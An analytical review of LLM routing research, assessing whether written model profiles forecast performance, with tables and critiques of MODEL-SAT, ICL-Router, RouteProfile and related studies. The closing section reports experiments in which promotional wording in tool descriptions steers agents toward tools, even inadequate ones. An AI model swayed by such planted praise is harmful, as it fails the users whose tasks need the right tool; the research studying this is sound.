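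On the test with 80 easy questions, X and Y get almost the same score, although Y makes twice as many mistakes. If the next task has only hard questions, the gap will be 10 points again. On a 20-question core task with the same mix, their scores would differ by less than half a question on average.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its top scores are too close to the ceiling, and to each other, to rank the leading models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes an index of saturation from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). The index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the top scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A gap of half a standard error gives an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02, which counts as low. According to Zhu, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that nearly half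 of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more often affected.

A saturated test can make a weak model look strong. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports results for 41 models on SNIPS, a test of whether a model can tell what a user is asking for. Of these, 32 scored above 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4%, but its combined score across the study's datasets was 0.208 out of 1.

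MMLU has a similar problem with strong current models, which answer most of its questions correctly. Suppose two of them would get 92% and 90% of MODEL-SAT's core questions right. If the scores are treated as independent samples, the 2-point gap has a standard error of about 1.3 points over all 1,000 questions and about 9 points on a single 20-question task. The profile would be weak evidence of which model is better overall and almost no evidence of which is better at law. Zhang and colleagues' filter against easy questions doesn't prevent this, because it relied mostly on small models from 2024 or earlier. MMLU's questions have also been public since 2020, so they could easily have ended up in training data.

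Harder core tasks would help. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that they could recover a model's published scores with a median error of 3.9 points from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. That figure is optimistic, because they chose the five using the same table of scores and again counted known scores as having no error. How quickly scores rise with capability matters too. Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark against general capability, and where the curve is steep, a small improvement takes models from low scores to the ceiling. Benchmarks with flatter curves distinguish models over a wider range of capability, so they would make longer-lasting core tasks. Whenever the core tasks change, evaluators have to run older models on the new ones before comparing their profiles with those of newer models.

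## Do written profiles forecast success on datasets the forecaster was not trained on?

Benchmark scores contain information about performance on other tasks, but a forecaster still has to find it in a profile and apply it to unfamiliar questions. Written profiles should be most useful on new datasets, which have no past results to look up. Li and colleagues and Lu and colleagues found that on familiar datasets, very different routers perform about equally well, and looking up past results works as well as almost anything else. Three groups have tested MODEL-SAT on datasets left out of its training, and their results differ.

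### The developers' own test

Zhang and colleagues ran MODEL-SAT on seven datasets with five candidate models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It averaged 75.28%, compared with 71.38% for the best single model, Phi-3 Small, and 74.16% for using the best model on each dataset. The forecaster's training included questions from two of the seven datasets, MMLU and WinoGrande, but none from the other five.

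| Dataset | Task | Phi-3 Small | Best model for the dataset | MODEL-SAT | Gain over best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (in training) | exam questions | 75.90 | 75.90 | 79.86 | 3.96 |
| WinoGrande (in training) | what a pronoun refers to | 77.11 | 81.22 | 82.24 | 1.02 |
| ARC-C | school science | 71.08 | 71.08 | 72.53 | 1.45 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions on a passage | 86.70 | 86.70 | 86.73 | 0.03 |
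| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 64.62 | 64.62 | 65.12 | 0.50 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 75.98 | 78.92 | 79.66 | 0.74 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 46.82 | 60.68 | 60.83 | 0.15 |

Half of the total gain comes from MMLU, which also supplies the questions behind the profiles. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a router can beat any single model there by sending law and physics questions to different models. On the five unseen datasets, the average gain is only 0.57 points. The percentages match the standard test sets, so the gains can be converted into numbers of questions. The gain is one question out of 3,270 on BoolQ, three out of 408 on MRPC, and 17 out of 1,172 on ARC-C. Even the ARC-C gain could be luck, because if the router and Phi-3 Small had different results on about 100 questions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one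 time in ten.

Even a small gain over this hindsight baseline is a good result, because a user can't know that InternLM2.5, for example, is the best of the five models on MNLI before testing them on it. On the five unseen datasets, Phi-3 Small averages 69.0% and the best model for each dataset averages 72.4%. MODEL-SAT averages 73.0% without having seen any results from those datasets.

However, Phi-3 Small was the best model on three of the five datasets, and a router that always chose it would have done as well on those three. The evidence of real forecasting comes from MRPC and especially MNLI. No model except InternLM2.5 scored above 56% on MNLI, so the router almost certainly sent most of those questions to InternLM2.5, even though its MMLU score was six points lower than Phi-3 Small's.

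It is less clear why the forecaster was right. InternLM2.5 was also the best of the five on WinoGrande, which, like MNLI, tests understanding of short sentences. If InternLM2.5 was one of the models used in training, the forecaster could have learned to associate its profile with success on such tasks, without learning any general rule about scores. Zhang and colleagues describe most of their 20 or more training datasets only by subject area, so it is also unclear whether any of them closely resembled MNLI.

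They repeated the test with other pools of models. The table below gives the average gain over the best model per dataset, recalculated from their scores.

| Candidate models | Gain on the two datasets in training | Gain on the five unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 2.49 | 0.57 |
| The same five and three weaker ones | 1.78 | −0.02 |
| The same five and two medium-sized ones | 2.19 | 1.00 |
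| All of the small and medium-sized models above except the weaker three, and three large ones | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| The three large models only | 2.23 | 1.38 |

MODEL-SAT roughly matches the hindsight baseline on unseen datasets in every pool, and does somewhat better in a few. The five rows use the same questions and many of the same models, so they aren't independent. Comparing the first two is still informative, because the weaker models (Phi-1, BLOOMZ and Zephyr) gave the router more bad options and the small gain disappeared. With the three large models, more than half of the gain comes from MRPC, where the router got 16 more questions right than the best model.

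### Reading the profile as text

Zhang and colleagues compared the version without an encoder, in which Phi-3-Mini reads the profile directly, with the full system on MMLU, ARC-C and TruthfulQA:

| Choice of model | MMLU | ARC-C | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.11 | 64.59 | 57.58 | 64.09 |
| Random forest on RoBERTa features | 73.75 | 68.05 | 61.44 | 67.75 |
| Phi-3-Mini reading the text | 74.71 | 70.58 | 61.70 | 68.83 |
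| Always Phi-3 Small | 75.90 | 71.08 | 64.62 | 70.53 |
| MODEL-SAT | 79.86 | 72.53 | 65.12 | 72.50 |

(The three scores for Phi-3-Mini actually average 69.00%, which doesn't change the ranking.)

The version that reads the text did worse on all three datasets than a rule of always using Phi-3 Small. This counts against the idea that a language model, even after training, can forecast simply by reading a list of scores. But the rule was hard to beat because Phi-3 Small was the best candidate on all three datasets, so none of them tested whether the version could recognise when a different model was stronger. MNLI and MRPC would have tested this, but the comparison left them out.

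These experiments also didn't compare MODEL-SAT with a router trained on the same questions but without profiles, so the results don't show how much of its success is due to the profiles. In the main test, the other methods were random choice and three programs that re-rank the candidates' answers. The re-rankers averaged 68.3% to 70.7%, below Phi-3 Small alone.

### A comparison by a rival group

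*ICL-Router* makes that comparison using eight open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and five datasets that no router saw in training: AIME, the logic puzzles of KORBench, MMLU-CF (a version of MMLU designed to avoid leaked questions), AGIEval (exams written for people) and HumanEval. The researchers ran each chosen model ten times per question and averaged the results.

| Choice of model | AIME | KORBench | MMLU-CF | AGIEval | HumanEval | Average |
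|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.79 | 37.80 | 60.67 | 59.02 | 73.91 | 49.44 |
| Untrained model reading written profiles | 30.33 | 40.67 | 60.48 | 58.08 | 75.20 | 52.95 |
| Best single model | 45.50 | 50.30 | 56.70 | 62.56 | 83.78 | 59.77 |
| EmbedLLM | 53.72 | 46.90 | 65.22 | 64.99 | 83.29 | 62.82 |
| RouterDC | 58.00 | 46.44 | 59.50 | 61.49 | 90.20 | 63.13 |
| MODEL-SAT, rebuilt | 56.84 | 44.53 | 64.45 | 60.08 | 89.02 | 62.99 |
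| Best model per dataset | 58.00 | 50.30 | 64.98 | 64.01 | 91.10 | 65.68 |
| ICL-Router | 58.00 | 53.03 | 64.99 | 67.29 | 89.04 | 66.47 |

MODEL-SAT scored 3.2 points above the best single model, so it forecast something useful about new datasets. But it scored 2.7 points below a baseline that uses the best model for each dataset, which it had slightly beaten in its developers' test. The researchers who ran this comparison had an interest in ICL-Router winning, and they tested their own rebuilt version of MODEL-SAT. Several of them also worked on LLMRouterBench, so the two papers' tests of rebuilt versions of MODEL-SAT aren't independent.

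EmbedLLM and RouterDC, which don't use written profiles, both finished within 0.2 points of MODEL-SAT. Both learn one vector per model from past results, and RouterDC trains its vectors so that questions end up close to the models that can answer them. For models whose past results were available in training, then, a written description brought no advantage on new datasets.

All three routers may simply have been choosing, for each new dataset, the model that did best on the most similar training dataset. Each new dataset had a close match among the five used in training, which included the olympiad problems of OlympiadBench and the short programming tasks of MBPP. Choosing models this way gives Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B for AIME and HumanEval and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for the other three, with an average score of 63.7%. If BBH instead of LogicBench is treated as the closest match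 for KORBench, the average is 62.7%. The three routers scored between these two averages, at 62.8% to 63.1%.

ICL-Router did better than this rule. Nearly all of its lead over MODEL-SAT comes from KORBench (8.5 points) and AGIEval (7.2 points), which have 1,250 and 1,576 questions, too many for chance to explain such gaps. On both, it also scored about 3 points higher than any individual model. A router that picks one model per dataset cannot do that, so ICL-Router must have distinguished between some questions within a dataset. This is the best evidence so far that a profile can add something on unseen datasets beyond a good guess about the kind of task, but the profile consists of 500 individual results in numerical form, not a written list of 50 averages.

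Yan and colleagues ran the remaining test of MODEL-SAT, on ARC-C, TruthfulQA and HumanEval. They measured a reward that is mostly accuracy (weight 0.8), with small deductions for cost and delay (0.1 each). Choosing among five smaller models, MODEL-SAT scored 0.57, while a random choice scored 0.52 and the best single model scored 0.59. Among five larger models, the scores were 0.62 for MODEL-SAT, 0.59 for a random choice and 0.67 for the best single model. On datasets it was trained on, MODEL-SAT had equalled or slightly beaten the best single model. MODEL-SAT isn't designed to save money or time, so the deductions may have lowered its score a little. They are unlikely to explain all of the 0.05 gap between it and the best large model, because that model's score includes the same kinds of deductions. Yan and colleagues were also comparing MODEL-SAT with a system of their own.

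MODEL-SAT beat a random choice on unseen datasets in all the tests. It beat the best single model in some tests but not others, and it matched the best model for each dataset only in its developers' tests.

### Using related datasets deliberately

Torti and colleagues built a router that makes the lookup of related datasets explicit. A classifier reads the new question and estimates how much it resembles each dataset in the training data, as shares that add up to 1. The forecast for a model is then:

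forecast = sum over known datasets of (share × the model's average score on that dataset)

Suppose a question looks 70% like a set of arithmetic problems and 30% like a science exam. A model with averages of 90% and 60% on these gets a forecast of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81%. A model with averages of 70% and 85% gets 74.5%, so the router would choose the first. (The real system also subtracts a penalty for cost.)

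In this method, a model's profile is a list of five or six average scores, which is shorter than MODEL-SAT's and just as easy to write out in words. Torti and colleagues left out each dataset in turn and tested their router on it. On the RouterBench benchmark, its average score after the cost penalty was 0.701, against 0.662 for both the best single model and a nearest-neighbour router. On SPROUT, another benchmark, their router scored 0.760, the best single model 0.758 and the nearest-neighbour router 0.753, so the advantage nearly disappeared.

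The nearest-neighbour router used the same embeddings and had access to every individual result, but it relied mostly on one known dataset, which was often the wrong one for choosing a model. Mixing several datasets protects against this mistake. A short list of scores can therefore be enough for useful forecasts on new datasets if the forecaster combines them sensibly, though how useful the forecasts are depends on the datasets.

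### Readers with and without training

The simplest way to use written profiles is to give them to a language model and ask it to choose among the models they describe. ICL-Router tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, without training it to choose. GPT-4.1 wrote the profiles from each candidate's test results and descriptions of the tasks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.95% on the unseen datasets, 3.5 points above chance and almost 7 points below the best single model.

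Most of the reader's advantage over chance came from AIME, where it scored twice as high as random selection. Only two of the eight candidate models scored above 10% on AIME, and their strength in maths would have stood out in any profile. On MMLU-CF and AGIEval, where the models differ little, the reader did slightly worse than chance.

Their rebuilt MODEL-SAT was based on the same Qwen2.5-7B and scored 10 points higher. Training on examples of success and failure probably explains much of the difference, although the profiles also differed and MODEL-SAT had an encoder. *RouteProfile* reports a similarly weak result without training. Matching questions to plain-text profiles by similarity scored 0.532, compared with 0.508 for random choice and 0.547 for the best single model.

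A stronger reader can do much better when the profile covers the right tasks. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose among eight models for 2,919 programming tasks of nine types, such as fixing bugs and writing tests. They varied the information in the prompt:

| Choice of model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 38.75 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with short descriptions of the models | 41.41 |
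| The same, with the type of task named | 41.18 |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.83 |
| Best model for each type, based on earlier tasks | 47.50 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with each model's scores by type | 47.74 |

Replacing the descriptions with scores raised the result by 6.3 points without any training, which supports the view that a written list of scores can be enough. But the scores covered the same nine types as the test, so Sonnet only had to find the right column and pick the highest number. It did almost exactly as well as a program that follows those two steps.

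The experiment also does not fairly compare prose with numbers, because the two prompts contained different information. The descriptions were general statements about each model, not summaries of the results behind the scores. Performance also depended on which model read the descriptions. With the descriptions alone, Qwen3.5-Plus reached 46.87, within a point of Sonnet's result with the scores, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 39.27, although it was the best of the eight models at programming. The prompt also included an instruction to prefer cheaper models when quality was comparable, which different readers may have interpreted differently.

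Training small readers on past results gave 46.2 to 46.7, whether the reader had 0.8 billion or 27 billion parameters. So on familiar types of task, a capable untrained reader with a table of scores can match a trained one. The ICL-Router result suggests that this isn't true of a weak reader on new datasets. Nobody seems to have tested a strong reader, such as one of the leading models of late 2026, with detailed profiles on new datasets.

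### Changing the profile and nothing else

The most direct way to test whether a forecaster uses a profile is to change the profile and see whether the forecasts change. Zhang and colleagues report only one such test, in which they reordered the profile's lines.

Exchanging the complete profiles of two models would reveal nothing about MODEL-SAT. The profile is all that distinguishes one candidate from another in its input, so the two models would simply exchange forecasts. Removing the profiles would give every candidate the same forecast. Four less drastic changes would be more informative:

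- Shuffling the 50 percentages among the 50 tasks keeps a model's average but puts its strengths in the wrong places. If the router stayed as accurate on new datasets, it would be using only the model's overall level, and one number could replace the profile.
- Exchanging only the law scores of two models should move legal questions from one to the other and leave the maths questions where they were. If both kinds moved, the forecaster would not be connecting scores with subjects.
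- Measuring each profile again with 20 different questions per task would change most scores by several points through chance. A forecaster that had learned a general relationship would give similar forecasts. One that recognised models by their exact scores would not.
- Replacing each profile with an arbitrary label, such as "model 3", and training the forecaster again would show how much it can learn about known models without any description. The results for EmbedLLM and RouterDC suggest that it can learn nearly everything MODEL-SAT does.

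No published study appears to have changed MODEL-SAT's profiles in any of these ways and then tested it on unseen datasets. Swapping whole profiles does make sense when the prompt also names the models. For instance, Sonnet may already associate Opus with good programming and ignore a profile that contradicts this. Zhou, Tang and colleagues describe a version of their prompt that calls the candidates Model-A to Model-H. This would prevent the model reading the prompt from relying on such associations, but their main comparison doesn't include this version.

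The wording around the questions also needs to be controlled for. Each dataset in a routing benchmark usually has its own fixed wording. In MMLU, for example, *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) notes that every question begins with a sentence naming the subject and ends with "Answer:". A router can learn to associate this wording with a model that does well on the dataset, which is useless for routing real requests. *Routing Without Embeddings* therefore removed the wording from the questions and kept the models' original results. Doing the same would make tests on unseen datasets more convincing, because a new dataset can share its wording with a familiar one. A router might then choose well by recognising the format rather than the abilities a question requires.

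### Probabilities, open-ended work and agents

All these tests of written profiles measure routing, and none checks calibration, which may worsen on new datasets. In the ADeLe experiments, the calibration error of a language model trained to predict success from the question's text almost tripled between familiar tasks and new benchmarks. MODEL-SAT's calibration could be tested by grouping the forecasts it already makes by predicted probability and comparing each group with the actual results. Because of how MODEL-SAT is trained, its probabilities would probably need adjusting first, and for the test to be fair, that adjustment would have to be based on familiar datasets.

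The unseen datasets also cover a narrower range of tasks than people give to language models. All seven in the MODEL-SAT test have a fixed set of possible answers. *ICL-Router* adds programming and competition maths, but acknowledges that its benchmarks don't specifically test conversation or following instructions. Someone would have to judge the quality of an essay or a piece of advice, and the choice of best model might depend on the judge's taste as well as the models' ability. A test on such tasks would show whether a profile made from exam questions helps predict performance on them.

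Agent tasks may be the hardest case. Zhou, Tang and colleagues took routers developed on single-answer programming questions and tested them on long tasks in which a model must plan, search through files and correct its mistakes. The nearest-neighbour router scored 14.3%, down from 47.2% on the familiar tasks. Four other small trained routers scored between 8.9% and 21.4%. All five did worse than random choice, which would have scored 31.3%.

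These routers had no profiles of the models. The researchers also tested a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained to choose a model after reading the task and short descriptions of the candidates. It scored 55.4%, far better than the other trained routers and close to the 57.1% for always using Claude Opus 4.6, but a router that usually chose Opus would score about the same. The researchers' own system, which used feedback on its earlier choices during the test, scored 62.5%. In a later run, GPT-5.4, one of the eight candidates, solved 75.0% of the tasks by itself.

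The differences among the top scores are uncertain because the test is small. The paper lists 176 tasks, but the percentages match whole numbers out of 112, which would make the gap between Qwen3.5-0.8B and Opus two tasks. The collapse of the other routers is much too large to be chance. Success on short programming questions was a misleading guide to success on long programming jobs. A written profile could help here only if it included results from tasks that take many steps, and MODEL-SAT's 50 sets of multiple-choice questions include no such tasks.

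## Does extra knowledge in the text help, and do profiles work for newly released models?

A written profile can state in one sentence a fact that a list of benchmark scores usually leaves out, and some of these facts matter more for a forecast than any score. One example is how much text a model can take in at once. According to the descriptions in *RLCascadeRouter*, the limit is about 256,000 tokens for Kimi-K2 and about 200,000 for GLM-4.6. A contract of 230,000 tokens would therefore fit in Kimi-K2 but not in GLM-4.6, however well GLM-4.6 does on short legal questions.

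### Facts that scores leave out

Most extra knowledge is less decisive than a hard limit. An expert could add the languages a model supports (Zhang and colleagues' example), its family, its size, what its developers trained it to do, and the faults its users have noticed.

Suppose a forecaster has learned from earlier models that accuracy falls by about 5 points when a question is in a supported language other than English, and by about 40 points when the language is unsupported. A user then asks about malaria drugs, once in English and once in Swahili.

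| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on medicine, tested in English | 80% | 75% |
| Supported languages | English | English, Swahili and 30 others |
| Forecast for the question in English | 80% | 75% |
| Forecast for the question in Swahili | 40% | 70% |

Without the line about languages, a router would choose model A for both questions. With it, the router should choose A for the English question and B for the Swahili one. If the line also changed the forecasts for the English question, the forecaster would be treating it as general praise for model B.

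The forecaster can learn those penalties only from examples in which models answer questions in several languages and their profiles list the languages they support. Zhang and colleagues don't report training or testing MODEL-SAT on examples like these, and all seven datasets in their main test are in English. The format makes the advantage they describe possible, but no results support it yet.

Other facts may add less because they overlap with the scores. Larger models tend to score higher, so a forecaster that already has 50 scores may gain little from knowing a model's size. A description of what a model was trained for can even mislead. *RLCascadeRouter* describes Intern-S1 as specialised for scientific problem-solving, but in its tests the model got 70.0% on the science questions of GPQA, tenth out of 13 models. Intern-S1 may still be better at science than at other subjects, since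 it came twelfth on average over all ten benchmarks, but a router that relied on the description for science questions would pass over nine better models.

### Profiles built from public information

*RouteProfile* is the most detailed study of what public information can contribute. It addresses the "cold start" problem, in which a newly released model has no recorded answers to a router's training questions. But the model's developers have usually published a model card and some benchmark scores.

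The researchers used four kinds of information: each model's family, a short description of the model, its reported scores, and the domain of each benchmark, such as maths or coding. They arranged these in a network of 25 models and 15 benchmarks. Links connect each model to its family and to the benchmarks it has taken, and each benchmark to its domain. They then made profiles in four ways:

- Plain text joins the public information about one model into a single description.
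- Merged text comes from a language model, Qwen3-8B, which rewrites the description of each item in the network using the descriptions of the items linked to it. After one round, a model's profile can include its family and its scores. After two, it can also draw on how other models did on the same benchmarks.
- Merged embeddings follow the same links, but a program adds up vectors instead of rewriting text. A high score gives a benchmark's vector more weight.
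- Trained graph profiles also consist of vectors. The researchers hid 30% of the information in the network and trained a small neural network to fill it in.

The test of the profiles used a router that needs no training. It turns each profile and each question into an embedding and picks the model whose profile is most similar to the question. The router chose among eight models on 12 datasets, with 50 questions from each. None of these datasets was among the 15 benchmarks in the network, but one of those benchmarks, EvalPlus, reuses the programming problems of HumanEval, which was one of the 12 datasets.

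As mentioned earlier, plain text scored 0.532, between 0.508 for random choice and 0.547 for the best single model. The per-question oracle scored 0.679. The other profiles depended on the number of rounds:

| Profile | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged text | 0.526 | 0.550 | 0.566 | 0.580 |
| Merged embeddings | 0.531 | 0.560 | 0.534 | 0.577 |
| Trained graph profiles | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.600 | 0.555 |

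At their best, the trained profiles closed half of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, and merged text closed a quarter. This is a good result for a router given none of the candidates' answers. More rounds of merging helped the text but eventually hurt the trained profiles. The researchers attribute the decline to over-smoothing, in which repeated merging makes all the profiles alike.

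Most differences between neighbouring scores in the table are too small to interpret. With 600 questions, a score near 0.55 has a standard error of about 2 points, and each result comes from a single run. Merged text leads the best single model by 3.3 points, or 20 questions. If the two had different results on 150 questions, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The researchers also tried four settings for the number of rounds, and 0.580 is the highest of the four scores. The steady rise from one round to four is more convincing than that score alone. The trained profiles' lead of 6.6 points, or 40 questions, would be hard to explain by chance, again assuming different results on 150 questions.

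Matching by similarity is also a crude way to use a profile. "Poor at geometry" and "excellent at geometry" are both about geometry, so both may be close to a geometry question. Merged embeddings avoid this by using scores as weights, but the usual measure of similarity, the cosine, compares only the directions of vectors, so it can miss differences in overall ability. If maths has the vector (1, 0) and history (0, 1), a model with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets the profile (0.9, 0.3), and a model half as good at both gets (0.45, 0.15). These profiles point in the same direction, so cosine similarity can show a router that both models are better at maths than at history, but not that one is twice as good as the other.

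### What a model's family adds

*RouteProfile* also tested which public information was useful. The table shows the scores with three rounds of merging.

| Information linked to each model | Merged embeddings | Merged text | Trained graph profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.502 |
| Scores and family | 0.551 | 0.552 | 0.519 |
| Scores and domains | 0.503 | 0.520 | 0.548 |
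| Scores, family and domains | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.600 |

When profiles contained only benchmark scores, routing was no better than random choice. Adding the model family improved routing by 5.1, 4.3 and 1.7 points in the three designs. It also helped in all three when the profiles already included domains, and the average gain over the six comparisons was 4.0 points. Adding domains helped less consistently. When the profiles already included scores and family, domains improved results by 8.1 points for trained profiles and 1.4 for merged text, but lowered them by 1.7 for merged embeddings. The average gain from domains over six comparisons was 2.3 points.

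A family effect is plausible because models in one family usually share much of their training data and design. If Llama models have been good at following a conversation and weak at competition maths, the next Llama model will probably be similar. A family name could therefore make up for missing scores.

However, the experiment may not have tested the effect of the name, because every model's description started from a description of its family, even in the rows without family information. The researchers added a link between related models, which lets the profile of Llama 3.1 8B draw on the scores of Llama 3.3 70B. The gain may therefore come from the relatives' test results rather than from anything an expert would know. All six comparisons also use the same 600 questions and eight candidates, so the same lucky or unlucky choices could affect all of them. The study did not vary size,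 training aims, languages or known faults separately, so family is the only kind of background knowledge with even this much evidence.

### Adding a new model by description

In a further experiment, *RouteProfile* trained two routers, GraphRouter and a small neural network called MLPRouter, on the answers of seven models. The researchers then froze the routers and added a new model, Mistral-Small-24B, using only its public profile. Besides the average score, they measured "correct use", the share of all questions that the router sent to the new model and that the new model answered correctly.

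| Profile | MLPRouter: score | MLPRouter: correct use | GraphRouter: score | GraphRouter: correct use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.532 | 0% | 0.532 | 0% |
| Merged text, 1 round | 0.610 | 0.7% | 0.541 | 0% |
| Merged text, 2 rounds | 0.592 | 0% | 0.610 | 0% |
| Merged text, 3 rounds | 0.594 | 0.7% | 0.503 | 0% |
| Merged embeddings, 1 round | 0.602 | 28.3% | 0.527 | 19.8% |
| Merged embeddings, 2 rounds | 0.612 | 2.0% | 0.547 | 7.9% |
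| Merged embeddings, 3 rounds | 0.624 | 27.2% | 0.613 | 41.1% |

The routers almost never used the new model correctly when given text profiles, and did so often but erratically when given embeddings. With MLPRouter, correct use fell from 28% to 2% and then rose to 27% as the number of rounds increased. The trained graph profiles were even more erratic, reaching 40% with GraphRouter after one round and at most 1.3% in every other case.

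Correct use is also a poor measure of routing quality, because a router could raise it by sending every question to the new model, including questions that another candidate would answer better. Using the new model brought little benefit here. MLPRouter scored 0.624 with its best embeddings and 0.610 with a text profile, even though it almost never used the new model with that profile. The difference is about eight questions.

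One reason for the failure may be that the embeddings of the plain-text profiles were too similar for any router to distinguish. Plain text scored exactly 0.532 with both routers and with the untrained router, as would happen if all three sent every question to the same model.

The result is weak evidence about how well language models can use profiles they read directly, because all the routers received the text as a vector produced by Longformer, an encoder from 2020. The routers were also trained on only seven models, which is very few for learning what differences between profiles mean, and the researchers tested only one new model. Testing a different new model, or training a router on 70 models, might reverse the ranking of text and embeddings.

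*RLCascadeRouter* also turns descriptions into embeddings, but its router used new models heavily. After the researchers replaced the three models it used most, it sent 98% of questions to the replacements. Without retraining, it scored 54.0%, which is 89% of the 60.6% scored by a router trained on the new pool. It was less good at choosing among the new models. It scored 66.0% on GPQA, compared with 86.8% after retraining, and 11.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 19.8%.

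The descriptions may not explain this result, though. For each model and type of question, the router also receives past accuracy, cost and other statistics from the training data. The researchers added these because descriptions "do not directly describe how individual models perform on different query types". They don't report a test with new models in which the router received only the descriptions.

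*Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) uses a language model with 3 billion parameters as a router. The router reads short text descriptions of the size and specialities of six larger models. At each step, it can reason by itself or send part of the question to one of these models, using the descriptions to help it choose. The researchers added two new models by putting their descriptions in the prompt, without further training, and the average score on four question-answering datasets rose from 0.458 to 0.463.

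That is a gain of about ten questions out of 2,000, well within chance. A router that ignored both new models would have done equally well, and Zhang, Feng and You don't report how often theirs called them. Ignoring them might even have been right, since the questions were about facts and one of the two, Palmyra-Creative, is, judging by its name, a model for creative writing. At most, the result shows that the extra descriptions did no harm to a trained model. But when the same small model, without training, split questions into parts and assigned each part to a model, adding the two descriptions to the prompt lowered its score from 0.305 to 0.254.

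### Adding a new model by its test results

MODEL-SAT takes more work, because a new model must first answer the 1,000 core questions. Zhang and colleagues added 60 models one at a time to imitate the pace of real releases. After each addition, the router chose among the newest model and the five best so far to answer each school science question in ARC-Challenge. They report "robust performance" throughout, without extra training.

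This test is closer to practical use than a test with one new model, but it is easy to pass because five of the six candidates were always models with good records. A router that never chose the newest model would also look robust. On ARC-Challenge, MODEL-SAT beat the best single model by only 17 questions in the main test, so even perfect stability would be weak evidence of forecasting. A more informative report would give, for each release, how often the router chose the newest model and whether that model was better than the alternatives on those questions. Sixty releases would be enough to check whether the router began choosing an unusually good new model immediately or only after it had joined the top five.

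*ICL-Router* reports a clearer gain. The researchers added five newer models to the original eight, each with a profile built from its answers to 500 questions. Average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.9% on the datasets used in training and from 66.4% to 69.9% on the others. Accuracy would not have changed if the router had ignored the new models, so it must have used at least some of them well. The researchers' rebuilt version of MODEL-SAT improved less steadily, and its accuracy sometimes fell when a model was added.

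The size of the gain is harder to judge because the new models included Gemma 3 12B, which is larger than the original candidates, and several models trained specially for reasoning. Adding strong candidates can raise the score of almost any router, and of the best single model. To separate the effect of good forecasting from that of a better pool, one would have to recalculate the best model for each dataset after each addition and see whether the router's lead over it grew or shrank.

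Five hundred questions may be more than necessary. Lai and Ye tested their router, RouteFM, on MMR-Bench, an image benchmark that they had left out of its training. With eight observed results for each candidate model, RouteFM beat the strongest competing router by 2.2 points. Eight answers are a very rough test, since a model that is right half the time could easily get two or six of them right. RouteFM probably makes up for this by having learned from many other groups of models which successes tend to go together.

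That figure also gives a way to measure the value of a description. An experimenter could give a forecaster eight results with and without the sentence "trained mainly on mathematics", then find how many extra results would improve the forecasts as much as the sentence did. The sentence would save a good deal of testing if it replaced 200 results, but would be unnecessary if it replaced only two. No published study seems to have made this comparison, though it would settle much of the argument about background knowledge.

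### Descriptions written by a model's maker

When a new model has no independent results, most of the information about it comes from the company that made it, and this information is often incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that only 26.9% of filled-in evaluation sections gave results such as performance scores. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 cards covered technical matters such as the model's design and evaluation metrics, but that cards often mentioned limitations without describing them in detail. Cards for popular models are somewhat better. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a keyword search found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

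A model's known weaknesses are the most useful thing a forecaster could learn about it, but its maker has the least reason to publicise them. None of the 13 model descriptions in *RLCascadeRouter* names a subject in which the model does badly, and without that information they contain little a forecaster can use. Ten of them list coding among the model's uses. The descriptions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both mention coding, but the models scored 84.5% and 52.1% respectively on LiveCodeBench.

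Promotional wording can also sway the reader. The evidence comes from a closely related task, in which language models choose a software tool, such as a weather service, from written descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools and edited the description of one. When they added that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and that models should use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used it more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised this to more than eleven times.

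The maker's name also had an effect. When the description credited the tool to Google, GPT-4.1 used it correctly in 66.7% of cases and the unlabelled copy in 46.5% (it could use both). Qwen2.5-7B showed no preference. Including a model's family in its profile may provide useful evidence about a new model, but some readers respond to a name even when it makes no difference. An experiment on family information should therefore check whether an invented name has the same effect.

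Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested empty praise and checkable facts separately. Four kinds of praise together, including uncheckable phrases such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 43 with GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification had no more effect than a single superlative.

In Wang's main tests, neither model ever chose a tool that lacked the language or region the task required, however the tool was praised. Praise had much more effect when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task. In one such task, the user wanted to email 120 people, and one of the tools could handle only three recipients. Over four tasks of this type, praise raised the rate at which nano chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. Mini was tested on two of them, and its rate rose from 0% to 21%.

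If models read profiles of other models in the same way, a line about supported languages should still affect their choices when the description is flattering, but "35% on Medicine" might not. That would be a problem for written profiles, because their most reliable content is numerical. The comparison is limited because Wang's main tests used two small models, which chose between tools rather than language models. Larger models might weigh numbers better. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded less to sales language than the other models did, although it sometimes chose a tool with the wrong coverage.

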